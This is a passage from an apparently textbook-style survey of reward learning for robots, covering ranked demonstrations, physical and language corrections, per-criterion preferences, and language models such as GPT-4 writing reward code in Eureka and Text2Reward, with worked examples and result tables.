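One remedy for suboptimal demonstrations is to rank them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, which fits a reward network so that higher-ranked demonstrations get higher total rewards. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of shorter clips cut from the demonstrations, so a dozen demonstrations can supply thousands of training pairs. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward that makes the teacher look nearly optimal.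 Because T-REX instead learns what distinguishes the better attempts from the worse ones, a policy trained on its reward can outperform all the demonstrations.

With 12 ranked demonstrations per game, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, it scored 221 and the best demonstration scored 32. In Hero, the one game where it did worse, it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. Its largest gain, in Q\*bert, came from a repeatable trick that did not appear in the demonstrations. The learned reward correlated poorly with the real score in that game, so the high score is not evidence that T-REX had inferred the right reward. T-REX also travelled further than the best demonstration with two simulated robots, one that runs and one that hops, but not consistently with a four-legged one.

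The demonstrations in these tests came from partly trained programs and were ranked by their true scores. When online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations instead, they put 63% to 88% of pairs in the right order, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. When trained on demonstrations by human novices, ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games.

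D-REX, the method from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning*, produces the ranking automatically. It clones the teacher's policy, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that noisier attempts are worse. T-REX then learns a reward from this ranking. On simulated robots and Atari games, the resulting policies could do significantly better than the teacher. But the ranking can only reflect what the teacher does better than chance. If the teacher always brings the cup too close to the laptop, the least noisy attempts will too, and the learned reward may favour doing so.

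Brown and colleagues also proved that a robot is certain to outperform its teacher if the gap between the best possible return and the teacher's return exceeds the sum of two errors. The first measures how far the trained policy's feature totals are from those of the best policy. The second is 2e / (1 − γ), where e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. With γ at 0.99, an e of 0.01 adds 2 to the required gap. The condition is easier to meet when the teacher is worse, because the gap is then larger.

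Data sets often combine demonstrations from many people of unknown skill. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the differences between these people instead of a ranking. Suppose two people contribute equal amounts of data, and 90% of one person's actions are good but only 10% of the other's. A good action then has a 90% chance of coming from the first person, so a network trained to predict who supplied each action also learns to separate good actions from bad ones. The percentages are unknown at the start, so the method alternates between estimating them and retraining the network. The resulting score for each action serves as the reward.

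The data would fit equally well with "good" and "bad" swapped, so an expert has to label at least one example. On simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well as methods trained only on the good data, even when just 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's data was good. It assumes that all demonstrators behave badly in the same way and differ only in how often they do so, but real people may make different kinds of mistakes. As with T-REX and D-REX, the supporting results come only from simulated robots and games, so there is little evidence yet that any of the three methods can correct for a person struggling to move a stiff robot arm.

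### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons as choices

People give robots other kinds of evidence too, such as pushing the arm away or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating all of these as choices from a set of options. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

ψ(c) is the trajectory that the option stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β is the person's consistency, as before. Someone who chooses this way is *Boltzmann-rational*: they pick better options more often, but not always. The different kinds of feedback vary only in their options and in how each option corresponds to a trajectory.

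| What the person does | Their options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstrates the task | Every trajectory they could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Pushes the arm | Every push they could have made | The planned trajectory, bent to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping at that point, or finishing the planned trajectory |

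Because every row uses the same formula, a program can use Bayes' rule to combine all this evidence into a single belief about the reward. The table also shows what each kind of feedback leaves out. For instance, if every path a push could produce ends at the destination, the push provides no information about how much the person values reaching it.

Nobody lists the options available in a demonstration, so the program has to assume them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to a worse reward. For example, someone might demonstrate path B because they can't reach far enough to guide the arm along path A or C. A program that assumes all four paths were available would infer that w₂ is less than w₁. If the person could only choose between B and D, they have shown only that time near the laptop lowers the reward.

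### Physical corrections

A person correcting a robot only has to recognise that something is wrong and push the robot in roughly the right direction. This avoids much of the difficulty of giving demonstrations, which require the person to perform the whole task.

A person's push moves the robot's arm at one moment, but the reward applies to a whole trajectory. The program computes a trajectory that passes through the arm's new position, has the same start and end as the planned one, and otherwise differs from it as little as possible. It measures the difference in a way that spreads the change smoothly over the neighbouring steps. It then changes each reward weight in proportion to the feature's value on the new trajectory minus its value on the planned one. This update is the maximum-entropy gradient with the planned trajectory's feature values in place of the model's average feature values.

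Suppose the arm has weights (1, 1) and is following path B when someone pushes it away from the laptop, bending its path into path A. The push makes the trip one second longer and reduces the time near the laptop by one second. With a step size of 0.25, the weights change to (0.75, 1.25), and the arm will choose path A on its next trip.

### Learning from when people step in

The timing of a correction is also informative. Someone who watches a robot arm for three seconds before grabbing it has found its behaviour at least tolerable until then. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned the timing and content of corrections into preference pairs. They used 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a Kinova robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

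From the content of a correction, they built pairs that ranked the corrected motion above the motion it replaced. They compared the two motions either as wholes or at 30 matching points. From the timing of the correction, they built pairs of successive moments before the person stepped in. In one version, they assumed that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until then, and in the other, that it improved up to a peak and then got worse. For each version, they trained a small neural network to score the robot's behaviour from features such as its distance from the goal and the smoothness of its motion.

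They then tested whether these scores could identify where the person wanted the object to go, and whether they could predict how soon the person would step in. These are the average errors from the runs they used to choose their settings:

| Source of the preference pairs | Error in inferring the goal (0 is perfect) | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and replaced motion, as wholes | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
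| Corrected and replaced motion, at matching points | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Rise to a peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

The content of a correction was more useful than its timing for inferring the goal, but timing was more useful for predicting the next intervention. A combination of the matching-points and steady-decline versions did well on both tests, but it was not significantly better than the best single version on either. The combination worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

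Wang and Fitzgerald trained the networks using the true goals and did not train a robot with the learned scores. Their results show that timing contains useful information, but do not yet show that a robot using it would need fewer corrections.

### Learning from people who react late

People can be late to correct a robot because they get distracted or wait to see whether it will recover by itself. An expert who takes over just before a robot hits a tree shows it how to avoid trees, but not how to stay on the path. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid, using a program as the expert. With the same amount of data, a policy that imitated the expert's interventions scored 4,165 when the expert reacted promptly and 3,343 when it reacted late.

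An earlier method treats everything the robot did shortly before an intervention as bad. This works less well with long delays, because the period before the intervention also contains good driving. Zhu and colleagues instead ask the expert to rate how late each intervention was on a four-point scale. A 1 means the robot had made a minor mistake, and a 4 means it had already crashed or the expert could no longer prevent a crash. The expert can give these ratings after all the driving is over.

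The labels let the program compare stretches of driving. If an expert at level 3 stepped in, the errors must have exceeded what they tolerate at that level. A stretch that an expert at level 3 or below allowed to continue must have contained less error. The program fits a cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed, to pairs of such stretches using the Bradley–Terry loss. It also adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains the cost function to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. Finally, it trains the policy to imitate the expert where the expert was in control and to keep the cost low everywhere.

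Human experts supervised three driving tasks in a simple two-dimensional simulator. These are the results for two of them, where a failed run is one that ended in a collision or in driving off the road or on the wrong side:

| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: failed runs | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions with lateness labels | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% |
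| Imitating the expert only | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% |
| Imitation plus pairwise comparisons | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% |
| Treating the driving before interventions as bad | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% |

In the third task, at an intersection, all the methods completed about half the runs, and the new method had slightly fewer failures. On the highway, people answered 2,200 pairwise comparisons, about as many as there were interventions, but learning from their answers hardly improved on imitation alone. Learning from the timing and lateness of the interventions helped much more.

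This advantage depended partly on the quality of the labels. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' own labels with the levels of delay requested in advance, the highway distance fell to 706 and 58% of runs failed. Without training on noisy expert actions, 99% failed, so the preference pairs from interventions alone were not enough to learn a usable cost function.

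## Using people's words as evidence about the reward

In the cup example, someone who chooses path A over path B may want the cup away from the laptop, or may just prefer a slower trip. A demonstration of path A would be just as ambiguous. Someone who says "Keep it further from the laptop" gives the reason directly, by naming a feature and which way to change it. If a robot tracks eight features and each could be too high or too low, that sentence identifies one of 16 possible complaints and can provide up to four bits of information, compared with at most one from a choice between two clips.

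A person who says "further" hasn't specified how far, and the robot has to connect "the laptop" with something it can measure. The methods in this section therefore use words, usually together with trajectories, as evidence about a reward that the robot still learns from data. Turning the words into a reward program is a separate approach.

### Remarks such as "slower" or "further from the pan"

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to learn a reward from remarks about how a motion should change. The person watches one trajectory instead of two and types something like "move further from the stove". *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a way to choose which trajectory to show.

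The program first has to learn what such remarks mean. Its training data are pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. The sentence expresses no preference. "Move faster" is correct whenever the second trajectory is faster, even if everyone would like the robot to slow down. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and a pretrained language model turns the sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. These lists are positions and directions in a shared *latent space*. Training minimises

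Loss = −log σ(ψ · (φ(B) − φ(A)))

where σ is the logistic function and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The loss is small when the sentence points the same way as the step from trajectory A to trajectory B. After training, "slower" is a direction in the space, and adding it to a trajectory's position gives the position of a slower version of that trajectory.

The reward network then learns from two assumptions, both expressed with the Bradley–Terry model. The first is that the person would prefer the imaginary trajectory at φ + ψ to the one they watched. The second is that they would prefer this imaginary trajectory to those that other remarks would have produced, because someone who mentions the pan when they could have mentioned the speed probably cares more about the pan. In simulation, using both worked better than using either alone.

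If the reward were a weighted sum of the coordinates, w · φ, the improved trajectory's reward would exceed the original's by w · ψ, whichever trajectory the person had watched. A complaint that the arm passed too close to the pan would then count as evidence that more distance is always better. A neural network can learn a reward that levels off, but it needs more remarks to learn where.

Hirota and colleagues tested how well the space captured the meaning of new sentences. The sentence pointed in the right direction for 85% of unseen examples in one simulated environment and 83% in another, and in the opposite direction for the rest.

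Ten people then taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook above a pan. They answered 20 questions with remarks and 20 with comparisons, and after every five questions they rated the trajectory that the learned reward scored highest. Remarks led to better ratings over the session. They also took 11.3% less time per question, including typing, because people had only one clip to watch. Remarks scored 23.9% higher on average in the survey. Nine people found remarks time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for remarks.

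This test somewhat favoured language because the program picked the pairs for comparison at random, and a well-chosen pair can provide several times as much information. The remarks also depended on 321 trajectories that the researchers had recorded beforehand, with sentences about only speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon.

Hirota and colleagues chose which trajectories to show using the mutual information between the person's likely remark and the reward. In simulation, this reduced the number of questions needed. In a further study with ten people, it produced slightly higher ratings than random choice, but the difference was not statistically significant. The robot asked 20 questions and had only 32 trajectories to show, so random choice would have covered most of the useful ones.

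### Combining a remark with a push

A push on a robot arm usually changes several features at once. In the earlier example, pushing the arm from path B to path A raised the weight on time near the laptop from 1 to 1.25 but also lowered the weight on travel time to 0.75. The person may have had no opinion about travel time. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues) uses what the person says during the push to work out which weights should change.

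Their program calls a language model twice. The first marks the features that the remark concerns. The second suggests a change to each weight, along with a confidence between 0 and 1. Both calls also receive the current weights, a description of the scene and the effect of the push on each feature.

Let δ be the change to one weight. Bayes' rule combines the push, the words and the prior belief about that weight:

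log P(δ) = Δδ − (μ − δ)² / 2v − δ² / 2p + constant

Δ is the amount by which the push changed the feature, and the first term comes from the Boltzmann-rational model of corrections. The second term treats the language model's suggestion, μ, as a noisy measurement of the change the person wants. Its variance, v, is small when the confidence is high. The third term keeps the weight near its current value, with a variance, p, that is close to zero for features the remark doesn't concern. Setting the slope to zero gives the most probable change:

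δ = (Δ + μ/v) / (1/p + 1/v)

If the words are uninformative, v is very large and δ is p × Δ, which is the update from a push alone. If the confidence is almost complete, δ is close to μ.

For the cup, let p be 0.25 for relevant features and 0.0025 for the rest. Suppose that for "keep away from the laptop", the language model marks only the laptop feature and suggests raising its weight by 1, with a variance of 0.25. For "careful!", it marks both features and suggests raising the laptop weight by 0.5 and leaving the other alone, with a variance of 10. The same push then has these effects:

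| What the person says | New weight on travel time | New weight on time near the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| "Careful!" | 0.76 | 1.26 |
| "Keep away from the laptop" | 1.00 | 1.63 |

The vague remark makes almost no difference, while the specific one keeps the weight on travel time from changing and more than doubles the change to the other weight.

In simulated driving on a road with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with pushes alone and 0.08 with QuickLAP. Using the words only to choose which weights the push could change gave an error of 0.30, so much of the benefit came from the suggested changes. The suggestions did about as well without the push term in the update, both in driving and in a robot-arm task. The simulated remarks referred fairly directly to the features, though, and the language model was still given information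 about what the push had done.

Abi Nader and colleagues then ran two user studies. In the first, 12 expert users watched the path that a Franka robot arm was supposed to follow, then corrected the arm with a hand controller while speaking into a microphone. Updates that used their words recovered the intended weights better than updates that used only their pushes, and the push term again added little.

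In the second study, 15 non-experts taught a simulated car using a steering wheel and speech. This time the full method had a lower error (0.46) than the version without the push term (0.57) or steering alone (0.58), and both differences were statistically significant. Participants also ranked the full method above the other two. They found it more understandable than steering alone (3.8 against 2.0 on a seven-point scale) and more collaborative (3.5 against 2.4), but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

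The method also took roughly three to six seconds to record, transcribe and interpret a remark in these studies, which is a long time in a moving car. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that smaller models running on the device could shorten the delay.

### Marking what matters in a demonstration

A neural network that learns a reward from a few demonstrations can easily base it on an irrelevant feature. If the person happened to stand on the left in every demonstration, the network may learn to reward moving to the right. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use a language model to specify in advance which parts of the state the reward may depend on. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses people's reasons for their preferences to reduce reliance on spurious features.

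The robot in *Masked IRL* hands over a mug of coffee. Its state consists of 19 numbers that give the position and orientation of its gripper and the locations of a person, a laptop and a table. Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", the language model should mark the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. The program could then set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but if the language model wrongly marked a number as irrelevant, the reward network would not receive information it needed.

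Hwang and colleagues therefore leave every number in place and penalise the network for depending on the irrelevant ones. During training, the program adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and measures how much the reward changes:

Loss = L(demonstrations) + λ Σ |R(state with noise in j) − R(state)|

The first part is the maximum-entropy loss for the demonstrations. The sum runs over the states in the demonstrations and over every irrelevant number j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Despite the penalty, the network can still learn to use a number labelled irrelevant if the demonstrations give strong enough evidence that it matters. The network also takes the instruction as input, so one model can serve many preferences.

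In simulation, a network that took the instruction as an input but had no mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach comparable accuracy. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

Two experts then guided a real Franka arm through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. To test the learned rewards on new preferences, the researchers chose the trajectory with the highest learned reward from a recorded set and measured how far its true reward fell below the best available. This shortfall was 44.8% smaller with the language model's masks than with no masks, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks.

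The robot can also use words to ask for a more useful demonstration. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), it names the feature it is uncertain about before the person guides the arm.

### Letting people name their own criteria

Suppose a robot has to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula, as it should, but drops the toast. People asked which attempt is better overall may well disagree with each other or with their own earlier answers. In Freeform Preference Learning, Torne and colleagues avoid this problem by asking people to compare attempts on each of their own criteria separately.

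One reward model handles all the criteria. It is a pretrained vision-language model that receives the video along with a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?" and outputs a number. Because the criterion is ordinary text, labels such as "speed", "fast" and "efficient" can all contribute to what the model learns about speed. The training loss applies the Bradley–Terry model to each criterion:

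Loss = −Σ log σ(R(better | c) − R(worse | c))

The sum runs over all pairs of attempts and all criteria c on which the person compared them. "Better" and "worse" refer to the person's judgement on that criterion alone, and the program discards ties. An attempt's reward is the sum of its scores at each step, and the model bases each score on everything that has happened up to that point.

The usual next step would be to add up the rewards and train a policy to maximise the total. Instead, Torne and colleagues train the policy to imitate every attempt in the data, good or bad, while telling it how that attempt scored:

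Loss = −Σ log π(action | state, c₁, R(τ | c₁), c₂, R(τ | c₂), …)

π is the probability that the policy gives to the action the robot actually took. The scores go into the text prompt, after the program has rescaled them so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. A clumsy attempt at plating toast might carry the text "speed: 0.5, smooth: −0.8, hygiene: −2.1". The policy thus learns what fast and slow attempts look like, and what hygienic and unhygienic ones look like. To get good behaviour, the researchers put high scores in the prompt. They can then collect new attempts, ask for more comparisons and retrain both models.

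They tested the method on four real tasks, with 20 attempts per method on each. These are the success rates:

| Method | Set a table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Put a cube in the chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
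| Overall preferences, more pairs to match the labels | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform preferences | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The new method's average is 38 percentage points above the next best method's. The individual figures are rough because each comes from 20 attempts, so 70% on the toast task is 14 successes and 30% is six. The cube task also favours the new method, because its prompt can specify a bowl and the other policies had no equivalent control. Without that task, the lead is still 33 points.

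For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs and gave about 1,477 labels, using 41 names for criteria. The researchers grouped the names into six topics and trained the policy on five criteria. The method based on overall preferences had 1,492 labels, each from a separate pair, but succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts, so the advantage of labelling by criterion didn't come from having more labels.

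Labelling was about 50% faster per label because people gave several answers about each pair of videos, but each pair took longer. If a label takes a little over half the usual time and a pair gets five labels, the person spends two to three times as long on the pair.

It is less clear how much people gain from naming their own criteria, rather than just having several. The toast task is the clearest test, because people wrote their own. The appendix lists predefined criteria for the other three real tasks, although the paper elsewhere describes people changing their criteria for folding shorts as the robot improved, asking first whether each fold had happened and later about wrinkles and alignment.

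The way the policy was trained also contributed to the results. In a simulated object-sorting task, the full method succeeded 84% of the time. A policy trained on the average of the same kind of rewards, without scores in its prompt, succeeded 18% of the time. Using overall preferences with scores in the prompt gave 79%, so on this task including the scores mattered far more than the number of criteria.

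Keeping the criteria separate can let a robot produce combinations of behaviours that are missing from the data. In another simulation, the demonstrations included fast and slow ways to put a nut on the left peg but only slow ways to put it on the right. When prompted to work fast and use the right peg, the robot took about a third less time than with a policy trained on overall preferences.

However, comparisons on separate criteria don't show how to trade one criterion off against another. In the cup example, a person would report that path B is faster and path A is further from the laptop. Both answers are correct however the person weighs speed against distance, so they don't show whether a second near the laptop is worse than a second of delay. A single overall preference for path A would show that. With Freeform Preference Learning, whoever writes the target scores in the prompt has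 to settle the trade-off by hand, and Torne and colleagues leave the automatic choice of targets to future work. Very high targets may also require behaviour far outside the training data, and the policy can only take criteria from the fixed set used in training.

### Where words mislead

People often leave out the most important part of an instruction. They might say "Stay away" without naming what to avoid, or "Table" without saying what to do about the table. Hwang and colleagues fill such gaps by giving the language model two trajectories, the person's demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration curves around a laptop and the shortest path doesn't, "Stay away" probably means to stay away from the laptop. The correct reading was among the language model's answers 76.4% of the time. The test was fairly easy because only one feature mattered in each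 case and a program had written the vague instructions.

Clearer instructions led to better masks, but not perfect ones:

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified by the language model | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarification removed many irrelevant numbers but also a few relevant ones. Removing a relevant number is probably worse than keeping an irrelevant one, because training then penalises the reward for using information it needs.

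Other remarks make sense only in context. In *QuickLAP*'s driving study, one person's "cone" came out as "coin". The language model still understood the remark because it had information that there was a cone on the road and no coin. Another participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle by mistake, and the words prevented the wrong update that steering alone would have caused. People also said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. In such cases the method relies more on the steering if the language model reports low confidence. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that this confidence is reasonably accurate but have not tested what happens when it isn't.

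A remark may also concern something the robot doesn't measure. Hirota and colleagues' method can't reliably interpret remarks about objects that were missing from its training data. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses this by letting a language model edit the list of features. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to all electronics and remove a feature for a wooden bowl that no longer matters. The model also writes the code that measures each new feature. The method then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

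In a simple grid world, this three-step procedure scored at least 0.91 out of 1 on seven kinds of faulty feature list. Asking the language model for a whole new list in one step scored between 0.64 and 0.99. Twelve people typed corrections for a simulated robot arm, in series of five. They rated the procedure as better at understanding their intent than a method that could only add features and one that could only remove them.

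The same procedure ignores how strongly people express themselves. "Stay even further away from the laptop" is a request for a larger weight, but the procedure uses the sentence only to decide which features belong on the list. If distance from the laptop is already on the list, the sentence has no effect, and only another demonstration can raise the weight.

Language models also fill gaps in instructions with common sense, which fails when someone wants something unusual. A person about to drink their coffee may want it right beside the laptop, and a model that defaults to keeping drinks away from electronics would misinterpret an ambiguous instruction from them. These studies were unlikely to reveal such errors because the researchers chose most of what participants taught. In the studies of pushes and feature editing, they showed participants the behaviour to teach. In the spoon study,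 they told participants to avoid the pan and left only the speed to personal taste.

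## Having a language model write the reward as code

When someone asks a robot to keep the cup away from the laptop, the request is evidence about the reward they want. A language model can also turn the request directly into a reward function by writing a short program that reads positions and speeds from a simulator and returns a number at every step. The person doesn't have to compare clips or guide the arm, because the model has learned a good deal about desks, laptops and spilled coffee from its training text.

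Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* that language models are better suited to writing rewards than motor commands. The models' training data contains very little about motor commands, which differ from robot to robot. Rewards are closer to people's instructions, because both mostly describe outcomes, such as standing up, rather than the torque in a hip motor.

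An engineer can also read the code, change one line and run it on a few trajectories to check the result. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Text2Reward* that a neural reward model is much harder to interpret and needs data from people first. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that a short program also runs quickly in simulators that train thousands of robots in parallel, where a large reward model would need a lot of compute. However, the program can only use quantities that the simulator provides, and a physical robot has to estimate those from its sensors.

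### From a fixed menu to free-form programs

Yu and colleagues gave the language model a menu of reward terms. Each term measures how far some quantity is from a target:

R = −w₁n(x₁ − ψ₁) − w₂n(x₂ − ψ₂) − …

x is a quantity such as the height of the robot's body, ψ is its target and w is a weight. The function n equals zero at the target and grows with distance from it. The language model only has to choose the targets and weights.

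GPT-4 writes the reward in two stages. It first rewrites the instruction as a description of the motion by filling in a template for that type of robot. Given a second prompt, it then turns the description into code that sets the reward's targets and weights. When the researchers left out the first stage and asked for an open drawer, the code often rewarded opening the drawer but not moving the hand toward the handle.

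The system uses a planner that repeatedly simulates possible actions a short way ahead and chooses those with the highest reward. Because the system doesn't train a policy, the user can watch the result immediately and correct it. Four instructions were enough to get a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk.

The researchers tested their system on 17 tasks, nine with the four-legged robot and eight with a simulated arm and hand. It reliably solved 90% of them. A language model that combined ready-made skills, such as walking in a given direction, solved 50%. The system also pushed and grasped objects with a real arm, after the researchers added a reward term to discourage movements too abrupt for the hardware. But it needed a new template for each type of robot, its menu had no rewards that change over time, and instructions such as "walk gracefully" were hard to express in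 it.

Xie and colleagues described the environment to GPT-4 as a set of Python classes and let it write any reward program, rather than choose from preset options. In one version, the prompt also included a verified reward for a similar task. If the program crashed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again, which reduced the error rate from 10% to nearly zero.

On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained on these programs did about as well as or better than policies trained on experts' rewards. The researchers had tuned the training settings for the experts' rewards, so the comparison slightly favoured the experts. The method also taught simulated robots six new movements, including flips and waving a leg. The researchers watched 100 attempts at each movement and judged 94% to 100% of them successful. They also used a real robot arm to run policies for picking up and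 stacking cubes.

After each round of training, a person can watch the policy and comment on it. When a four-legged robot lay down the wrong way up, a remark about its torso fixed the problem. In the version with example code, two rounds of comments raised the success rate on cube stacking from zero to almost 100%. Comments helped less when the first program was poor. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, based only on the videos and learning curve that an ordinary user would see.

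### How Eureka searches for a reward

In both systems, a person still had to notice that a reward had failed. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced later in 2023, automates the trial and error as well:

1. A script extracts the parts of the simulator's source code that define the robot's state and actions. GPT-4 receives this code, a description of the task and some general advice on writing rewards.
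2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of each other.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each program that runs.
4. A *task score*, supplied with the task, rates the trained policies and identifies the best reward.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward, along with the task score and the value of each reward component at intervals during training. It then writes 16 revised programs.
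6. After five rounds of 16 programs, the search keeps the best reward it has found. The researchers repeat the whole search five times from scratch.

A single task can therefore require training 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 policies. Eureka relied on a simulator that runs on graphics processors and can make training up to a thousand times faster.

Writing 16 programs at once protects the search against programming errors. If each program independently had a 50% chance of failing to run, the chance that all 16 would fail would be one in 65,536. In every environment the researchers tried, at least one of the first 16 programs ran.

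The component values in step 5 help GPT-4 identify why a reward failed. Suppose the arm delivers the cup but passes over the laptop. If the laptop penalty stayed close to zero throughout training, it was probably too small or measured the wrong thing. If the penalty was large but never fell, the training algorithm may have been unable to reduce it. The task score alone can't distinguish these cases. Without the component values, the average normalised score fell by 28.6% on a standard set of tasks. Revision also helped, since two rounds of 16 programs worked better than writing all 32 at the start.

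### Reading one of Eureka's rewards

The earlier weighted-sum example, for a robot hand turning an object, comes from a program that Eureka wrote. The program's inputs are the object's orientation, position and spinning speed, the target orientation, and the fingertip positions.

The first component compares the two orientations. The simulator represents each as a quaternion, a list of four numbers whose squares add up to one. The program multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, which gives 1 if the lists are identical. It then calculates

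difference = |sum − 1| / 2

rotation reward = exp(−30 × difference)

An earlier version had 20 in place of 30. The higher number makes the reward fall faster as the object turns away from the target:

| Error in orientation | Reward with 20 | Reward with 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 30° | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 90° | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A value of 30 rewards the hand more for correcting a small error but gives it almost no guidance when the object is a quarter-turn away.

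The second component measures the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip. The earlier version added this distance to the reward, which would have rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. The revision replaced the distance with exp(−10 × distance), which is 1 when a fingertip is at the object's position and 0.37 when it is ten centimetres away. The revision also added the penalty on spinning that shrinks at high speeds.

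Finally, the program returns the weighted total together with the three separate components, which Eureka needs for its feedback to GPT-4.

Reading the code also reveals a less obvious problem. A quaternion describes the same orientation when the signs of all four of its numbers are reversed. If the simulator reported the object's orientation with reversed signs, the sum would be −1, the difference would be 1 and the rotation reward would be practically zero, even with the object exactly on target. Whether this affected training depends on which signs the simulator used. An engineer who knows about quaternions can find such a mistake in a few minutes, but the code doesn't look wrong to someone who doesn't. A similar mistake in a neural network would be very hard to find.

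### What Eureka's results measured

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten types of robot. They reported that its rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

In the paper's breakdown, Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine tasks in one set and on 15 of 20 tasks for two robot hands. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the headline figure appears to count ties as wins.

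For the first set, they calculated

normalised score = (Eureka − sparse) / |expert − sparse|

Each name stands for the task score of a policy trained with that reward, and "sparse" means training directly on the task score. For example, if the policy trained with the sparse reward scores 10, the expert's 20 and Eureka's 25, the normalised score is 1.5, an improvement of 50% over the expert. If the expert's reward is hardly better than the sparse one, the divisor is small and even a modest gain looks very large.

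As with Text2Reward, the training settings had been chosen to suit the experts' rewards. But Eureka could choose among hundreds of rewards using the same score the researchers later used to evaluate it. They did train five new policies with each final reward, so Eureka's success did not come from just one lucky training run.

The free-form programs were clearly more capable than a fixed menu. Ma and colleagues gave the method from Language to Rewards a menu built, where possible, from the components of the experts' rewards. That method performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but fell far behind on tasks with complicated hands. Eureka also helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen repeatedly. The hand first learned to turn the pen to arbitrary orientations, then practised the spinning sequence. Without the first stage, it couldn't complete a single cycle.

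Many of Eureka's successful rewards were only weakly correlated with the experts' rewards, and a few were negatively correlated. When the search started from an expert's reward, it produced a better result than both that reward and Eureka's usual one on every task tested. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. This fits the grid-world experiment by Booth and colleagues, in which participants ranked the states sensibly but misjudged how rewards would add up.

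### Where the task score comes from

Eureka could rank its programs only because every benchmark task came with a score. Without one, somebody has to write it. This is easier than writing a reward for training, because the score can be sparse and is only used to evaluate finished policies. For the cup, it could be 1 for a successful delivery and 0 otherwise. But paths A and B would then both score 1, so the search would not favour the path that avoids the laptop. To express that preference, the engineer would again have to decide how much a second near the laptop matters.

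Ma and colleagues instead had a person describe how the running of a simulated humanoid should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward based on those comments. Twenty people unfamiliar with the work then compared a video of the resulting policy with a video of a policy trained on Eureka's best original reward. A large majority preferred the policy trained on the revised reward, which ran a little slower but had a more stable gait. The original score evidently didn't measure something people cared about, although the test covered only one task. Later methods such as REvolve made human feedback part of the search for reward functions.

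### Getting from the simulator to a real robot

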